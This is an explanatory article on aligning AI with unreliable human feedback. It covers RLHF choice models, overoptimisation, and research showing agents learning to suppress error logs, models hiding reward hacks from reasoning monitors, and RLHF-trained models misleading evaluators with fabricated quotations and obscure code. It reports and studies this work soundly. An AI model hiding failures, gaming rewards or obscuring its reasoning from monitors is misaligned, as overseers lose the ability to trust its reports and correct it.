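# Aligning AI systems with human objectives when human feedback is unreliable

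## How machines learn goals from human feedback, and what they assume about people

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want. Much of the difficulty lies in telling the system what that is. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, yet most people can read two replies and pick the better one. Developers therefore train many AI systems on human judgements, such as comparisons, ratings, corrections or clicks. The evaluator who makes these judgements may be an annotator, whom a company pays to judge, or a user, who judges while using the product.

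A person's feedback is imperfect evidence of what they want, because people overlook things, get tired, trust a confident tone and make choices they later regret. Any system that learns from feedback therefore needs a feedback model, an assumption about how a person's feedback depends on what they want. When this assumption does not match how people really give feedback, researchers call the mismatch misspecification. If the mismatch is bad enough, the system ends up competently pursuing something its evaluators never wanted.

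### From comparisons to a trained system

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its present form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught simulated robots and Atari-playing programs without giving them a score to maximise. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of this was enough to teach behaviours like a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define.

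Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who began by writing examples of good replies for the model to imitate. RLHF proper then took three steps:

1. Annotators rank several outputs that the model has written for the same prompt.
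2. Developers fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each output a score, so that the scores predict which output annotators would prefer.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, the trained system's rule for choosing what to do or say, so that its outputs score highly on the reward model.

Annotators preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and the researchers themselves.

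Reinforcement learning can need feedback on thousands of hours of behaviour. People are too slow to provide all of it, so a reward model predicts their judgements of the behaviour they don't review. In the 2017 experiments, contractors judged less than 1% of what the programs did. The reward model is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of true utility. True utility is how well an outcome serves what the person wants, whatever rating they gave it. The proxy can differ from true utility because the reward model mispredicts the evaluators or because the evaluators misjudge the outcome.

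### The standard choice rule

To fit a reward model, developers need a rule that links values to choices. The usual one is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

Here A and B are two outputs, and r_A and r_B are their values to the evaluator. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number t into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. The rationality parameter β measures how strongly choices follow differences in value. At β = 0, evaluators choose at random. If r_A exceeds r_B by 1, evaluators with β = 1 choose A 73% of the time, and evaluators with β = 5 choose it 99% of the time.

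Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, and roboticists call a person who follows it Boltzmann-rational. Christiano and colleagues likened it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The fit depends only on the differences between scores multiplied by β, so the same choices could come from a large difference that evaluators judged unreliably or a small one that they judged reliably.

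Other kinds of feedback can be modelled the same way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats each as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, even when nobody shows the person the options. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) formalise several kinds in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They treat a correction as choosing the corrected path over the robot's own, and pressing an emergency stop as choosing to have the robot stand still rather than carry on.

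The rule had to be adjusted from the start because it predicts that the error rate falls toward zero as the gap in value grows, whereas people sometimes press the wrong button even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random.

### What the rule takes for granted

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys the weaknesses of RLHF. It starts with the evaluator that RLHF assumes, someone whose desires fit a reward function and whose feedback depends on those desires, the example being judged and some random noise. This description contains four assumptions.

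Real evaluators often see only part of what matters, whereas this evaluator saw all of it. For example, annotators who watched a flat image of a robotic hand rewarded it for moving between the camera and an object, because they could not distinguish this from reaching for the object.

Methods that learn goals from human feedback assume that evaluators err only at random, so that their mistakes favour neither option. But in one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people with unlimited time to check machine-written summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors, and such misses all favour the flawed summary.

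The rule also treats what a person chooses as being in their lasting interest. Casper and colleagues object that reward models learn what people approve of, which can differ from what benefits them. The same concern applies to measures of engagement such as clicks, likes and time spent.

The rule also assumes that the system being judged cannot influence the evaluator's judgement. But a language model can sound certain when it is wrong, or win approval through sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Training reinforces either behaviour whenever it earns a better rating.

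The survey by Casper and colleagues divides the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could fix within the method, and fundamental ones, which would require a different method or additional safety measures. It classes carelessness and partial observation as tractable, and people's inability to judge difficult work and the ease with which a system can mislead them as fundamental. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp. For example, an evaluator who has all the information but no time to read it is in much the same position as one who never received it.

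### Why bias is worse than noise

Suppose a correct answer is better than a wrong one by 1, and β = 1. Then 73% of evaluators choose the correct answer and 27% choose the wrong one. These mistakes are frequent but do little lasting harm, because they mostly cancel out over many comparisons. The majority of five evaluators is wrong about 12% of the time, and the majority of 25 is wrong less than 1% of the time. Enough comparisons reveal both which answer is better and by how much.

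If the wrong answer is worded more confidently, and this adds 2 to how good it looks, the rule gives σ(1 − 2), so only 27% of people choose the correct answer. A majority of five is then right about 12% of the time, and a majority of 25 less than 1% of the time. Each further batch of labels gives the reward model more evidence that the wrong answer is better.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry rule can fit biased choices perfectly when the bias attaches to the answers themselves, as a preference for familiar formats does. The learned reward is then the true value, suitably scaled, plus the bias, and the choices may show no sign of the error. Testing the reward model on new choices by similar people would not expose the bias, because they share it.

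Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as η + βΔ. Here Δ is the difference in value that the evaluator would see after careful thought, β is the attention they give to the comparison, and η is a default pull towards one side that doesn't depend on either. In the example, η is −2 and βΔ is 1, so the log-odds are −1. Hiring more evaluators changes neither η nor β. Giving each evaluator the means to triple their attention raises βΔ to 3 and the log-odds to 1, which brings the probability of choosing the better option back to 73%.

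The formula also shows why an even split between two answers is hard to interpret. The answers may be close in value, or they may differ greatly in a way that hardly anyone notices, and the standard fit treats them as close in value in both cases. Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking when the majority prefers the better item in every pair. In Xing's example, A is the best of three items and C the worst, but evaluators are ten times as sensitive to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C. B's large margin over C raises its fitted score above A's, even though most evaluators prefer A to B.

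Real annotators seem to make systematic errors. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two collections of human ratings. This flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the shift may reflect real disagreement, because removing annotators also changes whose opinions are counted. Ghafouri and colleagues offer a more fundamental explanation than bias, which is that some answers express no preference at all, because people who must give a rating will do so even when they have no preference.

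Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how a wrong model of a person affects the goal a system infers from watching that person act. They proved that in the worst case a tiny error in the model can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. The proof relies on an adversary placing the person's quirks at exactly the actions in the data. Under a smoothness condition that rules this out, they proved that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to them never makes them switch to vanilla.

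Improving a model of human error therefore tightens the limit on how wrong the reward can be. But because the limit is proportional to the model's error, it is still large for a bias as large as the one in the example. Simulations also suggest that modeling human error accurately helps. In *Human irrationality* (2021), robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational sometimes learned that person's goals better than they could have learned a rational person's. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

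### What optimisation does to an error

Optimisation picks outputs that the reward model scores highly, including those with mistakenly high scores, so even a rare scoring error can come to dominate the selected outputs.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model can produce three outputs. Two have true quality 0.9 and 0.6, and the model produces each of them 49% of the time. The third has true quality 0.4 and appears 2% of the time, but a spurious feature leads the reward model to score it highest. Best-of-n sampling, the simplest kind of optimisation, generates n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. As n increases, the average score keeps rising, but average true quality rises and then falls. It rises from 0.74 with one draft to 0.84 with four because the reward model ranks the other two outputs correctly.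 With a hundred drafts, there is an 87% chance that the overrated output appears and is selected, and average true quality drops to 0.47.

Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so hard that its score keeps rising while true utility falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in GPT-3-era models, which are now several generations old. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

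The gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, the gain followed the curve d(a − bd), where a and b are constants for a given proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using runs of up to 1,000 drafts, and it still fit when they extended the runs to 60,000. The decline was smaller with larger proxies and more data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported a similar curve for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

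The gold model's labels followed its own scores, so it never mislabelled a pair. All the overoptimisation in these experiments therefore came from proxies that mispredicted a perfect evaluator. Gao and colleagues point out that labels that don't match what people intend would be another source, which their set-up leaves out. They also show that independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can shrink the true gain but cannot turn it into a loss. They attribute the decline mainly to proxies extending a pattern, such as "longer is better", to outputs where it no longer holds. An error that favours no output does no harm, because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes, a reward model that overrates everything by the same amount still ranks everything correctly.

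More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken at face value, this means that doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. For the smallest proxy, the data hardly distinguish this from growth with the plain logarithm, but they do rule out anything much faster. The same trend appeared when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels. Because that noise came from the Bradley-Terry rule itself, the result is reassuring about random error but doesn't show how biased labels would affect the trend.

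*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tests for bias more directly, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply. On 30 to 40% of these questions, publicly available reward models gave higher average scores to replies that endorsed the user's error than to replies that corrected it. Best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n replies, produced more agreement on those questions as n grew and less on the rest. Optimisation amplified the bias already in the scores, whether towards or away from agreement, and did not itself favour flattery.

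According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers can slow overoptimisation by collecting fresh feedback and refitting the reward model, but each round helps less than the last. If the people giving the new feedback have the same blind spots as the earlier labellers, the refitted model will learn the same bias.

### Where a remedy can intervene

Researchers can include the evaluator's ignorance or bias in the feedback model so that the fitting corrects for it. They can give the evaluator more time, better tools or someone to argue the other side, which raises β in Xing's formula. They can also collect hindsight feedback, which the evaluator gives after seeing the real or simulated outcome. A system that tracks its uncertainty about the goal can ask for more feedback, or act cautiously until it is less uncertain. Developers can also replace clicks or ratings,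 which are easy to collect, with a measure closer to what users want.

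## A software agent that hides its error messages

An AI agent does much of its work where its evaluator can't see it. A chatbot that searches the web reads pages its user never opens, and the user still rates the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A coding assistant can leave a log thousands of lines long that nobody reads to the end. Under partial observation, evaluators compare what they think the system did, whereas the standard choice rule assumes they compare what it actually did.

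*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what an agent learns from RLHF in this situation, using examples small enough to solve by hand. In the main example, an agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. Once the drivers work, the agent can install CUDA with ordinary logging, which records both success and failure, add `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards any error message but still records success, or stop. A log that ends with the drivers is therefore ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped there or may have tried CUDA, failed and discarded the error.

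### How suspicious the evaluator has to be

Working drivers are worth 1 to the evaluator, working CUDA is worth another 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The evaluator may also mind not being told about a failure, so a hidden failure subtracts a further r. The return of each run is the sum of these rewards and penalties.

| What the agent did after installing the drivers | What the log contains | True return |
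|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Drivers installed | 1 |
| Tried CUDA with ordinary logging and failed | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 |
| Tried CUDA with errors suppressed and failed | Drivers installed | −4 − r |
| Installed CUDA with either command | Drivers installed, CUDA installed | 11 |

Suppose that an evaluator who sees only the drivers in the log puts the probability of a hidden failure at h. Averaged over the two explanations, the log looks worth

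(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A logged failure is worth −4, and the evaluator can see that it is. Hiding a failure therefore earns better feedback than logging it whenever 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which works out as

h < 5/(5 + r)

If the evaluator doesn't mind hidden errors more than open ones (r = 0), the agent benefits from suppressing errors unless the evaluator is certain that it does so. At r = 1, the evaluator's suspicion must exceed 5/6, or about 83%, to deter suppression. Even at r = 5, when a hidden failure is twice as bad as an open one, the evaluator must think hiding is more likely than not. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect the threshold, because a success leaves the same log with either command.

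The threshold is so high because the innocent explanation for a log without errors is worth much more than a failure. At r = 1, an evaluator who is 80% sure that the agent hid an error still values the log at −3.8, slightly above a failure that the agent did not hide. The agent can exploit this without modelling the evaluator. The reward model learns from comparisons that logs without errors are better, and reinforcement learning then makes the agent more likely to use the command that produces them.

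All this assumes that h stays fixed while the agent changes. Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing any log. This evaluator would know that an agent trained to suppress errors never stops after the drivers, and that every log ending there therefore means a failure. Real evaluators would have to keep revising their suspicion as training changed the agent's behavior.

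### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors by comparing the true return of a run with its apparent return, the value that the evaluator expects after seeing the log. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging over everything a policy might do gives

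J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where J is the policy's average true return, J_obs its average apparent return, and E⁺ and E⁻ its average over- and underestimation errors. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF finds the policy with the highest J_obs, whereas the evaluator wants the one with the highest J.

Suppose r = 1, the evaluator's suspicion is 50%, and the installation works half the time. Installing CUDA with ordinary logging then has an average return of 3.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly. Suppressing errors lowers the true average return to 3, but the evaluator overestimates it by 1.5. RLHF therefore selects suppression, which has an apparent return of 4.5.

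This behavior is deceptive inflation, which means that the agent has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return than a reference policy, here the truly best one. "Deceptive" means only that the agent systematically causes false beliefs because they improve its score, and does not imply intention.

The other failure is overjustification, in which the agent lowers its average underestimation error but also its true return. It gives the evaluator a more accurate picture but does worse at the task as a result. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

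In their software example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installation logs only errors, so a success leaves the same log as not trying. A verbose option records the success but adds output the evaluator would rather not see. Relative to having Python alone, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success is worth 5 − r, where r is the penalty for the extra output, and a failure is worth −1. The table uses r = 1 and a success rate of one half. "Trust" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a quiet success when the log contains nothing about NumPy.

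| Agent's choice | True value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

At 10% trust, the agent learns to log verbosely, which lowers the evaluator's reward by 0.5 compared with the default command. At 90% trust, it learns to skip NumPy and still gets most of the credit for installing it. Its behavior switches at 30%. The agent doesn't learn to use the default command at any level of trust, even though it is the best choice, because at best it leaves the same log as stopping would, and it risks a visible failure.

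More suspicion doesn't always solve the problem in the CUDA example either. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so that the agent should stop after the drivers. An evaluator with a suspicion of 90% and r = 1 values the log from stopping at −4.4. A logged attempt averages −2.5, which looks better than stopping, so RLHF selects it. The agent then makes an attempt that will probably fail, mainly because logging it rules out a hidden attempt. When the success rate is below one third, an attempt isn't worthwhile, and no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the right policy. Suppressing errors always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because a failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success leaves a better one.

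Theorem 4.5 in the paper generalises from these cases. It assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that a given state of the machine always produces the same observation, and that the evaluator applies the standard choice rule to apparent returns rather than true ones. If one policy is optimal only by true return and another only by apparent return, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first.

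This follows from the equation for J_obs. The policy that RLHF picks has a lower J and a higher J_obs than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means its E⁺ is larger or its E⁻ is smaller. A larger E⁺ with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a smaller E⁻ with the lower J is overjustification.

The agent that skips NumPy inflates its apparent return, but it also meets the definition of overjustification because it avoids the quiet successes that the evaluator would slightly underrate. The definitions concern averages, so the labels can seem a poor fit for a particular piece of behaviour. An overestimation error does not prove that anything went wrong, because Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best policy looks better than it is.

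The theorem doesn't estimate how much true return the evaluator loses, but it also applies to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. Lang and colleagues consider their assumptions about the evaluator optimistic, since real people also reason badly about what they can't see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites experiments in which language models misled people with little time or expertise into overrating the models' work.

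### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

Part of the problem is misspecification, because standard RLHF treats feedback on a log as feedback on the run that produced it. If developers knew how likely the evaluator considered each explanation of each log, they could apply the choice rule to the averages the evaluator had in mind and look for rewards that reproduce the evaluator's choices.

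This works in the NumPy example. Comparisons between logs show how much better one looks than another. A failed NumPy installation leaves a different log depending on whether Python is installed, so comparing the two logs gives the value of Python alone. At 10% trust, a log that contains Python and nothing about NumPy looks worth 0.5 more than Python alone. Developers who know the trust level can divide 0.5 by 0.1 to recover the true value of a quiet success, which is 5. An agent trained on the corrected rewards uses the default command.

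In the CUDA example, the correction can fail even with perfect knowledge of the evaluator. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks both kinds are equally likely, the true values, 10 for each, fit the evaluator's choices no better than 0 for a success with ordinary logging and 20 for one with errors suppressed. A learner that settled on 0 and 20 would suppress errors.

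Theorem 5.2 describes everything that remains undetermined in this way. Let G be the true return function, which assigns a return to every possible run. Another return function G̃ fits unlimited feedback equally well if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to the set ker B ∩ im Γ. The matrix B contains the evaluator's beliefs, and multiplying a return function by it gives the apparent return of each log. Its kernel, ker B, contains the changes to the returns that average out to zero for every log, so that the evaluator's choices stay the same. The set im Γ contains the return functions that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap the ambiguity.

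When the evaluator sees everything, only the constant c is left undetermined, and it is harmless because it raises every run's return equally. Under partial observation, the ambiguity can change which policy is best. More comparisons don't shrink it, because every return function in the set predicts the same choices. The learner needs another reason to prefer one function, or has to act cautiously while several remain possible. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which some of the functions that fit lead to worse behaviour than ignoring partial observation would.

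When the ambiguity is zero, a small error in the account of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a limited error in the inferred returns. By Theorem 5.4, if the error in B is at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the error in the inferred returns is at most ρ · ‖G‖ · Q. Here ‖G‖ is the size of the true return function, and Q doesn't depend on the error in B but grows large when the beliefs come close to leaving an ambiguity.

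In the NumPy example, a small error in the developers' estimate of the evaluator's trust can change what the agent does. If the evaluator's trust is 10% and the developers estimate it at 12%, they infer that a quiet success is worth 4.2 instead of 5, and the agent still does the right thing. If they estimate it at 15%, they infer a value of 3.3, and the agent chooses verbose logging again.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on synthetic evaluators with r = 1. They gave the learner the evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs, and also gave the belief-aware version the exact beliefs. Each method learned the same policy in all ten training runs.

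| Setting | Standard RLHF learned to | Belief-aware RLHF learned to |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success rate, 50% suspicion | Suppress errors | Suppress errors |
| CUDA, 10% success rate, 90% suspicion | Try CUDA with ordinary logging | Stop after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy, 50% success rate, 90% trust | Stop after Python | Install with default logging (best) |
| NumPy, 50% success rate, 10% trust | Install with verbose logging | Install with default logging (best) |

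The standard method missed the best policy in all four settings, and the belief-aware method found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second setting to luck, since their theory leaves the same kind of ambiguity there as in the first. Only the two NumPy settings are therefore clear successes, in an environment where someone had written down every belief in advance. The test confirms that the mathematics works but provides no evidence about whether anyone could write down a real person's beliefs in the same way.

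### Whether anyone can know the evaluator's beliefs

A full model of an evaluator's beliefs would need a probability for every possible history of the machine behind each log, and these probabilities differ from person to person. Even if the evaluator were perfectly rational, developers would have to know what sorts of agent that person expected to meet. They can't learn these beliefs from the same choices they use to learn the person's values, at least not without further assumptions about how people err. People reading a log also don't hold a probability distribution over the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

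Lang and Forré develop that suggestion. In their model, an evaluator values a run by its features, such as whether a robot hand grasped the ball. Each feature has a true strength in the run and a strength the evaluator believes it has. The true return is the sum of the true strengths, weighted by how much the evaluator cares about each feature, and the feedback is the sum of the believed strengths with the same weights.

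The robotic hand earned approval by hovering between the camera and the object, which convinced the evaluator that it had grasped the object. Suppose a grasp is worth 1, and the true strength of "grasped" is 0 because no grasp occurred. Standard RLHF attributes the approval to hovering. A learner that knows the evaluator was mistaken about the grasp infers that grasping is worth 1 and hovering is worth 0, so it still learns the right values from the approval.

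The model also covers people who see everything but can't judge it. Someone can read every line of a mathematical proof and still misjudge the strength of the feature "correct". Developers also don't need to collect feedback on every kind of run. If the evaluator's beliefs about the material they judge span all the combinations of features that can occur, the ambiguity disappears, and the learner can work out the value of runs that the evaluator never saw or couldn't have assessed.

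Developers still don't have a list of anyone's features, so Lang and Forré require only a belief model that covers the exact one, meaning that it can represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the exact model allows. Roughly, this holds if a linear formula translates the model's features into the person's, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened. If a covering model also leaves no ambiguity, developers can use it in place of the exact one.

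Lang and Forré propose looking for such features inside large AI models. Interpretability researchers already use sparse autoencoders to translate a language model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise. This translation is also linear. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper reports no experiment with it. A richer set of features is more likely to cover what a person has in mind, but it gives the learner more weights to determine from the same feedback. The system would have to represent the evaluator's mistakes as well as the facts, since a model that represented only whether the hand had grasped the ball couldn't explain the approval.

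Other responses reduce how much the evaluator has to guess, without addressing beliefs. Lang and colleagues mention combining quick judgements of logs with a smaller number of more laborious judgements by people who see the whole run. Another idea is to let evaluators ask the agent about the things they care about, such as whether it suppressed any errors. That requires a way to get honest answers about what the system knows, an unsolved problem that researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

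### A penalty that reached a model's written reasoning

In the installation examples, the log depends only on what happened on the machine. Current language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, so the model itself writes the log that developers check.

Google reported an accident of this kind in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes its safety work on a new model. During a training run, a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well on a task without properly doing it, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can reduce such a penalty by using fewer reward hacks or by writing about them less.

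According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning could have mistaken the drop in shortcut-related terms for progress.

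Most shortcuts, almost 64%, still left some trace in the reasoning at the end. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. But in a similar run that Google did after the reasoning was no longer visible in this way, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The result resembles deceptive inflation because the model's record of its own behaviour improved while the behaviour got worse. Google didn't measure what any evaluator believed, so we can't tell whether the result meets the formal definition.

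Google tries to keep the reasoning informative by not rewarding or punishing it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes the company's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. He also quotes its appeal to other developers to keep reasoning transparent. He thinks such policies have so far prevented serious damage to monitoring, but that monitoring is getting harder anyway, possibly in part because of indirect pressure on the reasoning.

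## Evaluators with three minutes to check an answer

An evaluator who can see all of a system's work may still lack the time to check it. Someone with a few minutes for a long argument or an unfamiliar program will skim it, test the obvious cases and rely partly on how convincing it looks. A system trained on these judgements can earn higher ratings by making its answers more convincing, even if they are no more accurate.

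Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They reported that RLHF made language models better at convincing evaluators but not at the tasks themselves. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. A re-examination published there a year later attributes much of the result to faults in the training code.

### Unintended sophistry

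Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward measures whether an output is correct, and the human reward measures whether an evaluator with limited time thinks it is. RLHF maximises the training reward, a cheaper proxy for the human reward.

The proxy shares some of the evaluators' weaknesses, but a trick that works on the proxy may not work on people. In earlier research, a summariser trained with a simple automatic score produced barely readable summaries, which any reader would reject. Errors that people also miss do more harm because nobody rejects them.

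Wen and colleagues use the term U-Sophistry (unintended sophistry) for cases where training makes a model better at misleading people without its developers intending it. They contrast it with I-Sophistry, in which researchers deliberately induce the behaviour through prompts, training data or a reward that encourages cheating. They describe their own result as U-Sophistry that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices", and the later dispute is about whether their practices were standard.

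### Two tasks and three reward signals

The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established which answer was correct.

The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

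The starting models were versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion parameters each, which is small by today's standards. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways and the programming model in one:

- **Reading, task-specific reward.** A reward model learned from 8,525 human judgements of answers and their supporting arguments. The people who made these judgements had no time limit.
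- **Reading, general reward.** A reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two models and pick the better reply.
- **Programming.** There were too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The programming rule came from a pilot study, in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). Results from the full set of tests correlated less strongly with evaluators' verdicts (0.49).

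To judge the models, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They started with 45 and 20 people respectively, but dropped those who did badly in a trial phase, for example by agreeing with whatever the model argued. The remaining evaluators were therefore probably harder to mislead than average.

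Readers had three minutes to choose between the two answers and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. For each task, evaluators judged the pre-RLHF and post-RLHF models' outputs on 250 questions, without knowing which model had produced each output. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one.

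### Higher approval without higher accuracy

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

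Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points, from about 52% to about 50%. The starting model for programming solved about 35% of its problems.

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise reflects how the model presented its wrong answers rather than a change in which questions it got wrong.

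RLHF made evaluators worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on the reading task. Their error rate rose by 7 points in one setting and 16 in the other. Greater generosity alone would not explain this, because about half the answers were correct, so accepting more correct answers would have roughly offset accepting more wrong ones. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

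The error rate rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The programming group was small, though, and its result only just reached statistical significance. Evaluators tried at least as hard when checking the trained model's answers. Readers used the full three minutes for both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

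Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the oracle reward and asked people to judge the models' answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers rose much less. They took this as evidence that flaws in the training reward had caused the misleading behaviour, and that their reinforcement learning code worked.

### How wrong answers became more convincing

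Before RLHF, many of the model's bad arguments were easy to dismiss. In one case it began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After RLHF, it tended to stick to one answer and support it with invented or selectively chosen quotations. One argument about open-access publishing contained economic statistics that Wen and colleagues identify as fabricated, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

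Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow.

For one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and evaluators easily found the mistake because it was in a clearly separate function. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%, but evaluators couldn't follow its nested loops, so they relied on their own tests, all of which it passed.

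Probing, a standard detection method, did little better than chance on the models of Wen and colleagues. A probe is a small classifier that looks for signs in a model's internal activity that an output is false. In earlier research, a similar probe scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues concluded that success in detecting deliberate deception may not carry over to the unintended kind.

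### What three minutes allow

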